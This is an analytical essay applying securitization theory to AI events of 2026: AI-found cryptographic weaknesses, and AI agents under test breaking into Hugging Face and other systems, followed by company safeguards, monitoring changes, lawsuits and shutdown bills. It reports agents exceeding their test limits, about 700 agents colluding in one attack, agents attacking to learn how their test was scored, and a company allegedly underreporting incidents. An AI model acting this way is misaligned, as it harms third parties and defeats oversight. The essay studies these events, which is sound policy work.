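On 27 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than a hundred other companies published an open letter on AI-enabled cyberattacks. They said organizations had only months to prepare and that hospitals and water treatment plants were among the likely targets (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). The letter followed several breaches involving advanced AI models, including one by OpenAI's own (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The day before the letter, OpenAI admitted that it could have acted sooner to prevent that breach.

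Some of the companies raising the alarm had built the models that justified it, and they knew more than anyone about what those models could do. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them reason to look both powerful and responsible. Hansen and Nissenbaum had noticed that technical authority lets experts become securitizing actors while appearing to be above politics. The warning may well have been right, but an outsider who doubted it would have had to rely largely on the companies' own evidence.

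### A secret discovery in cryptography

This dependence was even greater in the first week of December 2026. Much of the internet's security relies on calculations that are easy to do but extremely hard to reverse. A large enough quantum computer could reverse the commonly used ones, so governments had already begun moving to "post-quantum" cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers but uses different mathematics.

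On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up this move immediately. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the agency's explanation that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The NSA did not specify which cryptography was affected.

The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery was new and valid. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the centre had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse declined to name the algorithms and referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA.

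Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December. Researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

The statement hardly sounds like a securitizing move. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public, and the remedy they supported, replacing vulnerable algorithms, is close to pure riskification. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes an American official who assured people they didn't need to hoard food. The exceptional part was the secrecy, because academic cryptographers normally publish attacks so others can check them.

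### Who could contest the claim?

Outside experts had to guess what the companies had found. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concluded from the wording of the official advice that 256-bit elliptic curves, a very common form of encryption, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Two British academics gave different readings in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*. Vladi Sassone understood the weaknesses to be theoretical, with no practical use for now. Eamonn Postlethwaite thought the cause could be a new attack using ordinary computers, a better quantum algorithm or better error correction in quantum computers, and said that no public information made any of these more likely.

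The people who knew more could vouch for the discovery but not show it to anyone. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which makes a simple mistake less likely, though both gain from a reputation for powerful models. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, had been briefed and called the discovery "a big deal", but couldn't give details. The NCSC is more independent, but it heard about the discovery from the NSA.

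Cryptographers have particular reasons not to take the NSA's word. The agency protects American systems but also breaks foreign ones, and it once put a back door into a random number generator (Cook, 2026, *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*). Many suspected it of doing something similar to the standard elliptic curves. In October 2026, researchers at Anthropic showed that the numbers behind those curves came from an ordinary random number program that used the time as its starting point. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, describes rewriting the procedure to verify this. Outsiders could check that claim in October, but nobody could do the same in December.

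Anthropic and OpenAI are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. This is a sensible precaution against criminals, but it could also make the companies' claims harder to check by keeping some of the best tools from academics who want to test them.

Mathematicians should eventually be able to settle the factual question of whether the weaknesses exist, but who should hear about them first and how long everyone else should wait are political questions. Telling the US government first gave an agency that spies on foreign communications early knowledge of flaws in systems that people around the world still used. The companies can defend that decision, but it wasn't neutral between countries, even if it is called responsible disclosure.

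The discovery also didn't determine how quickly to act. The NSA wanted faster action immediately, and the two companies moved their own migration from several years away to the first half of 2027. The NCSC used the American advisory to stress the importance of its existing timetable, which gives the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030. The three timetables would differ somewhat anyway because they cover different systems, but each also reflects a judgement about how much cost and disruption the danger justifies.

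### Why secrecy and expertise can still help

The companies had a strong reason to keep their methods secret. If they had published them, attackers could have used them before hospitals and banks had replaced their systems, and public debate would not have protected those institutions in the meantime. Publishing only the name of an algorithm would still have shown attackers where to look.

It is less clear that companies should do such research at all. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) quotes a news report that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using its AI on problems that might break cryptography, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". The companies' joint statement instead cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Both positions are reasonable,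 and company executives have so far chosen between them.

Experts can also calm exaggerated alarm. After the Estonian attacks, the security analyst James Lewis mocked the idea that they had crippled the country. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks, one of them on a weakened form of AES, a cipher that protects data almost everywhere. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) why nobody needed to panic. The attack worked on a version with 7 rounds of scrambling instead of the usual 10 to 14, and the attacker would first need encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ messages of their choosing, which would take more than a trillion years to produce at a trillion per second.

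Green was more concerned about the other attack, on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. It roughly halved the scheme's security in bits, so an attack that took 2¹²⁸ steps, for example, would now take about 2⁶⁴. Anyone could run the code to recover keys from a weakened version of the scheme.

On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the new post-quantum standards. Caputo and colleagues report that independent cryptographers judged it impractical. Woollacott reports that Britain's NCSC told organizations to keep to their existing timetables (*Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, 2026).

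In these cases, outsiders could calm people because they could see the results. But even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the secret discovery was. The blogger int08h declared a widely used elliptic curve "probably cooked" while admitting to having no idea how badly, and Bitcoin's price plunged. Secrecy caused some of that alarm, and the companies and the government issued coordinated statements on 5 December partly to contain it.

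Companies can keep an attack method secret and still let others test the claim that it works. If the attack is practical to run, its discoverers can prove the claim by recovering a secret key chosen by an independent cryptographer. This would reveal which algorithm is weak, but not how to break it. For attacks too slow to run, governments could give outside mathematicians security clearance to examine the work, and set a date for publishing it. Anthropic and OpenAI gave no publication date in their statement.

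## Which account best explains the response to the AI break-ins of 2026?

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed or confirmed that AI models under test had entered outside organizations' computer systems. None of the companies had intended this. Securitization theory and its three rivals each imply a different reaction to such an event. Companies, prosecutors, lawmakers and regulators all reacted within about five months, so researchers can compare the four accounts on the same evidence.

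The most serious case involved Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. It announced on 16 July that an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little human direction, had broken in. Five days later OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, investigated the attack. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Anthropic's four cases were smaller. In each, a model working alone attacked real systems during a test that an outside partner had mistakenly left connected to the internet.

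### What each account predicts

If the Copenhagen School's theory fits, speakers should have claimed that the survival of a nation or humanity was at stake, an audience should have accepted this, and officials should then have suspended normal rules. If Corry's riskification fits, officials should have added safety margins and strengthened safeguards, and kept both whether or not anyone found a culprit. On Bigo's view, security agencies should have absorbed the break-ins into their existing work, gained wider mandates, monitored more and shared more data. If technification fits, officials should have delegated to expert evaluators, with little argument among everyone else.

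Some evidence would fit several accounts. For example, Corry would call a new monitoring system a safeguard, and Bigo would call it a security routine. To choose between the accounts, we need predictions on which they disagree. Securitization requires a break with the rules, but riskification does not. Technification implies that the public leaves the matter to specialists, while a securitizing move needs the attention of the public, or at least of a parliament. Bigo would also expect much of the security work to have started before July.

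### The companies add safeguards

OpenAI (2026) called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident" when it accepted responsibility on 21 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, went further, calling it a "warning shot" for the company and the world. OpenAI used that phrase to introduce a list of engineering changes, though a speaker could also use it to introduce a demand for emergency powers.

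OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on the latest models it planned to release. In late August it was still holding back its largest planned run until smaller ones had produced more evidence that the models would behave well. It also isolated its tests more thoroughly and monitored them more closely. When a monitor raises the most severe kind of alert, staff now have 30 minutes to show that it is false, and should pause the activity if they can't. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, which is precaution in Corry's sense.

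OpenAI had safeguards that might have prevented the attack, but it had left them out of these tests. In later experiments, the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT cut by more than a hundredfold a model's tendency to attack infrastructure. OpenAI also estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Both findings come from the company's own reconstructions, made when it knew what to look for.

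Anthropic searched its test records after OpenAI's disclosure and reported three break-ins on 30 July. On 9 September it reported that it had found a fourth while preparing records for METR, then scanned about 481 million transcripts without finding another as serious. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic conceded that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence where it needed several. Extra layers are a standard engineering safety margin, because each protects against the failure of the others.

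Anthropic also paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. It had dropped its formal promise to pause in February, so a short pause after an embarrassing failure did not depend on that promise. A long pause that let competitors get ahead would be a harder test. Some of Anthropic's other precautions came too early to be a response to the break-ins. In April, its security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen defences, which took about 150 product engineers off their usual work.

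### Outside experts with limited access

Outsiders were able to correct OpenAI's account of its own models. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test was scored. OpenAI had first said the agents were after the answers.

But OpenAI decided what the investigators could examine. It set the dates and excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to its own infrastructure and its plans for preventing another attack. It could also remove any non-public information from METR's report, although METR says that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was lost. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It admitted that some of its judgements in drafting the report reflected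 a worry that companies might stop inviting investigators. Official air accident investigators don't need an airline's invitation, because the law gives them access to the evidence.

METR has called for broader investigations that would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's fixes would work, according to The Decoder. Anthropic later agreed to give METR wide access for an initial eight weeks and to let its employees share confidential information.

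This delegation is good evidence for technification, since two competing companies turned to the same small organization. But METR's report also gave outsiders material for their own arguments. Its figure of about 700 agents, for instance, also appears in the lawsuit that California later filed against OpenAI. The experts therefore helped others start a political debate, although Hansen and Nissenbaum worried that expert authority would close such debates.

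The evaluators were also part of the problem. Anthropic's four break-ins happened in tests that an outside partner had built. On 4 August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during one of the institute's own tests. In response, Anthropic asked outside testers of unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow new rules, such as checking before every test that the model is properly isolated. Experts carried out much of the response, but the break-ins also left them less free to decide how to do their work.

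### Did Washington use or seek emergency powers?

The most drastic federal measure of the summer came on 12 June, about a month before the attack on Hugging Face, when the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic had to disable both models for every customer in the world. *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* traces the order to a reported warning from Amazon that users could get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic restored Fable on 1 July after strengthening its filters.

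The federal government does not appear to have issued a comparable order after the break-ins, although by then AI models had attacked companies. One possible reason is that customers were using the Anthropic models in June, while the model mainly responsible for the July attack had never left OpenAI, which had deactivated it within days of the disclosure. Securitization theory suggests another reason. Wæver observed that people thinking about security normally look for a human opponent, and the break-ins had none. The June order concerned people who might misuse a model, and export law focuses on foreigners in particular. With only two events to compare, it is hard to say which reason mattered more.

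President Trump had also signed an order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) describes a clearinghouse for security information and a voluntary arrangement for companies to consult the government before releasing advanced models. The order explicitly rules out compulsory licensing, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The tests for which models count as advanced are classified, so outsiders cannot debate where officials have set the limit. The order combines technification with secrecy, but it was government policy before the break-ins.

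The White House kept to this plan. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told a security conference on 4 August that regulation would "strangle growth, development, and innovation" and be obsolete within 48 hours, as CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026) reports. Cairncross wanted companies and government to share information instead. At the same conference, the acting head of the federal cybersecurity agency praised the new clearinghouse as a way to report software flaws found with AI's help. Bigo's account fits this well, because security officials treated the attack as another reason for work they had already planned. It fits the voluntary scheme less well, because the scheme gave those officials little new authority over companies.

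On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, members of Congress unveiled a bill that would give the government emergency power to shut down or restrict dangerous models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The AI Kill Switch Act had support from both parties. It would make leading companies build a shutdown mechanism and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it (Stan, 2026, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*).

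This is the clearest case of securitization in the response, but even a shutdown power need not be exceptional. Regulators can already ground a type of aircraft or order contaminated food off the market. Whether this power was exceptional would depend largely on what evidence the department needed and whether a company could appeal. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, had more reason than most to be alarmed but did not endorse the bill. He asked for mandatory public reporting of attacks by AI agents (The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks*). Mandatory incident reporting is an ordinary rule in many dangerous industries.

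Senator Bernie Sanders made a more dramatic move on 2 December, when he declared AI a "national emergency" on the Senate floor and demanded a pause in the development of advanced systems. Only the president can declare a national emergency (Gioino's *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (2026)), so Sanders resembles Austin's example of someone who tries to name a ship without being appointed to do so. His declaration could still win support, particularly as he will be in the Senate majority from January. However, it is weak evidence about the break-ins, because he appealed to general warnings from AI researchers and executives (Raw Story's *Alarms blare as 'unprecedented threat' facing US roils lawmaker* (2026)).

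### California sues OpenAI

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under two ordinary state laws. One prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices, and the other lets the state act against public nuisances, which interfere with rights a whole community shares. In the complaint, Bonta alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents (Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026)).

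Some of the complaint's language would suit a securitizing move. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, quotes the complaint's description of the models' actions as "destructive, deceptive, and adversarial". Bonta also argued that OpenAI was putting critical infrastructure and the public at risk. A researcher who coded only its wording might well classify the complaint as threat language.

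The remedies Bonta seeks are much less dramatic. He wants a judge to order safer practices, make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations, and impose penalties of up to $2,500 per violation on each of two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe up to $200,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The court could count many more, for example by treating each misled customer as a separate violation. Either way, the court orders would probably matter more than the penalties.

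OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The other companies' disclosures partly support that. But California also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public, and similar failures at other companies would not excuse that.

### Europe disputes the reach of its own law

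The European Commission already had a law that treats loss of control over advanced models as a risk for developers to assess and reduce. The Commission's powers to enforce these duties began on 2 August, twelve days after OpenAI's disclosure, but the date had been fixed long before. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave documents to the Commission's AI Office. According to a Euronews report summarized in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. All three concern the conditions that make harm possible, which is consistent with riskification.

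On 9 October the European Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models. It lists 60 independent experts on the panel, all of whom have signed a declaration of confidentiality. One of them, Hjalmar Wijk, has the same name as one of METR's investigators at OpenAI and is very probably the same person. If so, companies and regulators were relying on some of the same few specialists, as one would expect under technification.

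By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or be delayed until January, according to unnamed Bloomberg sources cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

Lawyers disagree over whether the AI Act applies to the break-ins. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the break-ins happened during tests. But the Act also requires developers of the most advanced models to assess risks that may arise from development as well as from use, and the exemption doesn't cover testing in "real world conditions". Legislators probably had planned trials in mind, so that phrase would be hard to apply to a model that reached the real world by accident.

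The internal research model that did most of the damage in the OpenAI attack was never for sale. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, became publicly available on 9 July, two days before the main attack on Hugging Face began. A court might therefore decide that the exemption protects OpenAI only for the more dangerous model. That would be an odd result for a law based on risk, since a model can do serious harm before anyone sells it.

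### How well did the predictions do?

| Account | Prediction | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securitization | Claims about survival | Sanders declared a national emergency, but not specifically over the break-ins | Weak support |
| Securitization | An accepting audience | No legislature or court endorsed such a claim | No support |
| Securitization | Suspended rules | Lawmakers proposed a shutdown power; the June export order came earlier | Weak support |
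| Riskification | Safety margins | OpenAI held back training, and Anthropic added layers of defence | Strong support |
| Riskification | Stronger safeguards | Both companies isolated and monitored their tests more closely | Strong support |
| Routine securitization | Wider mandates | US agencies gained little authority, and the EU's powers were already due | Weak support |
| Routine securitization | More monitoring | Companies watched their own models more closely | Partial support |
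| Routine securitization | Data-sharing among agencies | Officials promoted a clearinghouse planned before the break-ins | Partial support |
| Technification | Delegation to evaluators | Companies invited METR, and the EU consulted its panel | Strong support |
| Technification | Little public argument | Bills, a lawsuit and open disagreement followed | No support |

The phrase "warning shot" and the fact that governments asked for information fit all four accounts. More monitoring fits at least three. Its fit with Bigo's theory is less clear, because that theory is about officials who watch people, and here companies were watching software.

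Normal rules stayed in force after the break-ins, which counts against securitization. The public argument counts against a strong version of technification, in which experts settle the matter among themselves. Much of the federal security work began before July, which supports Bigo's account over any in which the attack itself produced the response.

Riskification's predictions fit the response best, but they were also the easiest to meet. Almost any company whose product had attacked a third party would promise better safeguards, however it thought about security. Whether the safeguards last is a harder test, and the evidence so far covers only a few months.

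### The case for ordinary politics and law

Riskification describes the new safeguards well but does not explain why the companies adopted them. OpenAI and Anthropic had customers to reassure, were preparing to sell shares to the public, and could expect lawsuits. Florida had already sued OpenAI in June, alleging that the company released a product it knew could harm consumers. A company that may have to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it, even if nobody uses the language of security.

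Ordinary politics could easily become a label for whatever the other accounts fail to explain, so this account needs predictions of its own. If it is correct, officials should mostly use existing laws, the accused should be able to contest the claims, and much of the argument should be about blame and money. The California case fits all three predictions. In Europe, officials relied on an existing law, and lawyers disputed its reach in the usual way. The bills in Congress are also ordinary politics, even where they would create strong new powers.

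Unlike riskification, liability also explains why California wants a court to find that a particular company did wrong. The two accounts overlap in the public nuisance claim, because a judge who ordered OpenAI to contain its models properly would impose a safeguard as well as assign blame.

Ordinary law explains less well why OpenAI held back its largest training run before any court had told it to. Fear of lawsuits may have contributed, but OpenAI reported that its safety work had caused significant costs and delays to its research, and better documentation or a narrower test programme would have been a cheaper defence. Corry's account explains the decision better because the company was guarding against a future model as well as answering for a past one.

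Law and precaution can also work against each other. OpenAI disclosed that one of its teams had noticed unauthorized activity by an agent in late May. That disclosure is useful to anyone trying to prevent another attack, but also to California, which alleges in its complaint that the company ignored obvious signs in the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. Other companies may decide to write down less or invite fewer investigators. Mandatory reporting, which Delangue proposed, would give them less choice.

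## Does treating AI as a security matter make people safer?

The break-ins of 2026 led to stronger safeguards and a lawsuit but not to new emergency powers, which may or may not have made anyone safer. Wæver pointed out that a country has "security" in the political sense when it faces a threat and has taken some measure against it, whereas in everyday speech more security means less danger. People who face no threat have no reason to talk about security. A government can therefore keep adding security measures without making its people any safer.

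Rita Floyd recalls in an interview, *The ethics of securitisation* (Sardoc and Floyd, 2021), that as a student she believed governments would finally protect nature if they treated it as a security issue. Her research on US environmental policy under the Clinton administration found that the main result of this approach was cleaner military bases. After the George W. Bush administration dropped the subject, it largely vanished from the agenda rather than returning to ordinary politics, because the armed forces wanted to train without environmental restrictions.

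A security label can narrow AI policy in a similar way. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, does not focus on bias, which can harm people without threatening the state.

### Over-securitization

Critics of the AI race use the term over-securitization for treating all progress in AI as a threat to national security. They accept that some uses of AI may need exceptional treatment, but complain that a general alarm about AI, or about Chinese AI, doesn't help officials identify them.

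In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a powerful model that anyone could download. American officials had two reasons for concern. A rival country had nearly caught up, and people anywhere could now strip the safeguards from a capable model. Critics think Washington concentrated on the rivalry. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published that July as *Winning the Race*, encouraged American companies to release open models too. Competing to release open models does nothing to stop dangerous ones from spreading, whichever country makes them.

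Governments could instead reserve exceptional treatment for particular dangers, such as the open release of models that help people build weapons. Nuclear arms control worked partly because negotiators divided the problem. American and Soviet treaties limited long-range missiles and bombers but left out most battlefield weapons.

AI is harder to divide into dangerous and harmless types than missiles are. Inspectors can measure a missile's range, but one general-purpose model can write software, tutor a child and break into a bank's computers. Officials can still distinguish between ways of releasing a model, as OpenAI did when it planned to limit Astra's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers.

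Over-securitization may also speed up rivalry. In January 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that tight chip controls might leave only the United States and its allies with the most powerful models, and that this temporary lead might become lasting. Critics reply that other countries tend to arm themselves or form alliances against a dominant power. They also doubt that a technological lead matters so much, because most wars are limited and often decided by political will. The United States left Afghanistan in 2021 despite having far better technology, and the Taliban returned to power.

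Afghanistan is poor evidence about the wars people fear most, in which a great power thinks its survival is at stake and uses all its force. In 2015, seven years before the main export controls, Beijing set a target of making 70% of its own chips, so American alarm about AI did not create China's wish for independence. Alarm can also lead to calls for restraint. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* reports that after the 2026 break-ins, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for slower development of the most advanced AI.

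The argument about power and public debate is harder to answer. *Reconstructing desecuritisation* (Hansen, 2012) notes that accepting a security claim may give a government the right to withhold information. Citizens may then never learn the facts that would have made them want to return to ordinary politics. The classified tests in Trump's June 2026 order already keep one such decision from the public. The Pentagon also used security law against Anthropic when the company refused its terms.

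Defenders of a stronger state role can reply that someone will hold power over AI in any case, and the public has more control over a government than over a company's executives. Voters can remove a government, and courts can restrain it, as one did when it blocked part of the Pentagon's action against Anthropic. This is a good argument for public authority over AI, but it supports emergency authority only if ordinary laws are inadequate.

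### Security as a reason to deregulate

Law professor Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that security claims have become a reason to regulate AI less. Abiri calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". It holds that a month of extra speed matters more to national security than any danger oversight could prevent. The title adapts the Cold War idea of mutually assured destruction because, Abiri argues, each country drops its safeguards to keep up with the other and both become more vulnerable.

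In January 2025, President Trump presented AI safeguards as a threat to American technological leadership. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and warned that authoritarian governments were using AI to strengthen their armed forces. In March, OpenAI told the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030".

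In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which supporters said the country needed to avoid losing the race to China. The Senate, the most important audience for this security argument, was not persuaded and removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Trump then pursued the same goal through a December order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

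Abiri accepts that AI raises real security problems but asks whether deregulation would solve them. One assumption behind the Regulation Sacrifice is that speed produces a lasting lead. Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. But even a small lead can last for years if both countries advance at the same pace, with the leader staying, say, six months ahead. The figure is stronger evidence against the claim that deregulation would widen the gap, especially as Chinese companies narrowed it while their government was regulating generative AI.

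Abiri also questions the assumption that rules slow innovation, citing research on environmental regulation that includes a review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which found generally small effects on competitiveness. Abiri credits environmental standards with creating the carmakers Tesla and BYD. The comparison is imperfect because emissions rules gave carmakers a reason to sell a new product, and subsidies helped people buy it, while a rule that delays an AI model may not encourage anything new. Abiri's argument requires only the more modest finding that good rules do little harm to competitiveness.

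The last assumption is that moving faster would make the country safer. Abiri expects it to make the country less safe, with more cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, then easier access to biological weapons, and eventually systems that nobody can control. Events in 2026 support the fear of more cyberattacks. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company based in New York, and LawAI reports that they also broke into a non-public Australian government health portal. No foreign adversary was involved, and the United States had endangered a domestic company and an ally through weak safeguards on its own technology.

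But security language has also helped regulation, as with Biden's reporting rules and the American testing body that outlasted them. Abiri's evidence therefore counts only against security claims that present falling behind as the danger.

### When one country's defence protects others

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use Buzan and Wæver's distinction between positive and negative links to explain why security claims can have such different effects. The link between national and global security is positive when countries share a danger, so that protecting one also helps the others, and negative when countries treat each other as the danger.

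Their clearest example of security policy making people safer involves biological weapons. A government that fears AI will help terrorists make a pathogen might require developers to limit what their models can do in biology, and require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. It would be acting to protect its own people, but people abroad would also benefit because a pathogen can cross borders. Other governments may want such rules too, since none of them wants private groups to acquire weapons that rival its own. Trump's 2025 action plan called for federally funded researchers to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, although it also criticized regulation as red tape.

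An attacker can get around a national rule by ordering from a supplier in another country. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells answer that a government can act at home first and then negotiate over whatever it can't solve alone. Starting at home is easier than persuading many governments to start together.

Their second example is the theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learns during training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Washington might force companies to guard their weights because of its rivalry with China, but better security would also keep out criminals and terrorists. How long this protection lasts depends on what others release. If a Chinese company publishes a similar model six months later, the protection lasts six months, which is useful if hospitals and banks spend the time repairing their systems.

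Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells support their case with the history of biological weapons. In their account, states dismantled their programmes for national security reasons and only later negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States wanted to reduce the chance of its adversaries acquiring such weapons, and the world became safer as a result. Since the Soviet Union cheated on the convention, the American decision to dismantle its programme is a better precedent than the treaty, but the United States gave up little by making it.

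The precedent therefore suits some AI measures better than others. A developer can remove dangerous biological knowledge from a model and still sell a useful product. The United States would sacrifice far more by giving up the lead in AI as a whole, so Nixon's decision is a poor guide to whether Washington would do it.

When governments instead treat the rival as the threat, they militarize AI, spend more on the race and take less care, and agreements become harder to reach. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that a country that expected its rival to gain an insurmountable advantage might even attack the rival's data centres to prevent this. They conclude that the effects depend more on what a speaker calls the danger, and which measures follow, than on whether the speaker wants to protect the nation or humanity. This qualifies Sears's view that national securitization crowds out protection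 for humanity. It is also easier to apply, because anyone can ask whether a rival country would welcome a proposed measure.

### Floyd's conditions for a just securitization

Floyd's theory of just securitization offers a more demanding test. It adapts the just war tradition, a centuries-old body of thought on when war is permissible and how to limit it. In *Symposium introduction*, Floyd sets out five conditions for starting a securitization and others for conducting and ending it.

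Floyd's theory would hardly apply if Congress required government approval of advanced AI models by law, as Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would, and included clear criteria and a right of appeal. The theory concerns measures that most reasonable people would normally find unacceptable. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells similarly think that reporting rules fit within normal politics, but that a system to register, monitor and control all AI above a certain capability would probably need securitization first.

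Suppose instead that a president imposed an approval requirement overnight by emergency order, with secret criteria and no appeal. The table shows how Floyd's five conditions apply to that order.

| Condition | What Floyd requires | The emergency order |
|---|---|---|
| Just reason | A real and sufficiently probable threat to the survival or essential character of a political or social order, an ecosystem, a species or individuals | Disputed for human extinction; easier to show for a model that helps people make weapons |
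| Just referent object | People, or something that serves basic human needs | Passes if it protects people; fails if it protects a technological lead |
| Right intention | A sincere aim of protecting what the speaker says is threatened | Fails if officials want to punish critics or favour certain companies |
| Proportionality | More expected good than harm, counting only the protection sought | Uncertain, and military or commercial gains don't count |
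| Chance of success | Better prospects than less harmful options | Doubtful, since Congress could pass an ordinary approval law |

The order of the conditions matters because Floyd holds that no other condition can be met without a just cause. Suppose officials saw a 1% chance that a new model would help someone kill a million people, and expected that requiring approval would halve that chance. The requirement would save 5,000 lives on average, which could easily outweigh the harm of a delay. But if 1% is not "sufficiently high", there is no just cause, and the emergency order is unjustified however large its expected benefit. Floyd's summary of the theory gives no figure, so two people who agree about the danger could still disagree about whether the order is justified.

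A measure that is unlikely to succeed can still meet the condition on success if every milder option is even less likely to succeed. Even so, requiring approval before release would not have prevented most of the damage in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had not released the model mainly responsible. Preventing a similar attack would require official approval before training or internal testing, which would be much more intrusive.

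Floyd's rules on conduct would restrict the order further. Officials should address only the threat that justified the order, do as little harm as possible and respect certain human rights. An approval office that checked a chatbot's political opinions as well as its knowledge of pathogens would break the first rule. The emergency must also end once the threat has gone. The threat from AI may never go away, since each new model can bring new dangers, and this is a good reason to make approval a permanent requirement under ordinary law.

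Floyd's chapter *When Is Securitization Morally Required?* argues that even a just securitization is usually optional, and becomes a duty only after governments have tried feasible, less harmful measures at least once and seen them fail. She makes an exception when the evidence already rules out the alternatives. A government under missile attack, for instance, need not try diplomacy before shooting the missiles down. People who fear a sudden loss of control over AI think this exception applies, because nobody could learn from a failed first attempt. The case for emergency action would be stronger if compulsory testing and reporting had failed, but Congress has not yet tried them.

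Floyd's critics question how useful such conditions are in practice. The criminologist Ian Loader compares securitization to a moral panic, in which officials have little time to consider ethics and may deny that they are doing anything exceptional. Floyd replies that there is usually some time. In Britain, two weeks passed between Boris Johnson's first request that people with coronavirus symptoms stay at home and the legal lockdown.

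Paul Roe, a scholar of security studies, objects that a parliament can pass harmful measures slowly and after full debate, and that security policy covers much more than emergencies. In his example of burglary, police can arrest the burglars, homeowners can fit alarms, or a city can give young people better prospects. The equivalents for AI would be punishing attackers, isolating dangerous tests and reducing the rewards for rushing. Floyd concedes that routine security measures need their own ethics, with more attention to fair procedures and public consent. Such an ethics would suit an approval law better than her current theory does.

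### Can the theory say when alarm is warranted?

Floyd once defended the Copenhagen School for leaving it to others to decide whether a threat is real. In *Securitization theory and securitization studies* (2006), published under her earlier name, Taureck, she argues that the theory is a tool for finding out what security does, so moral criticism of it is misplaced.

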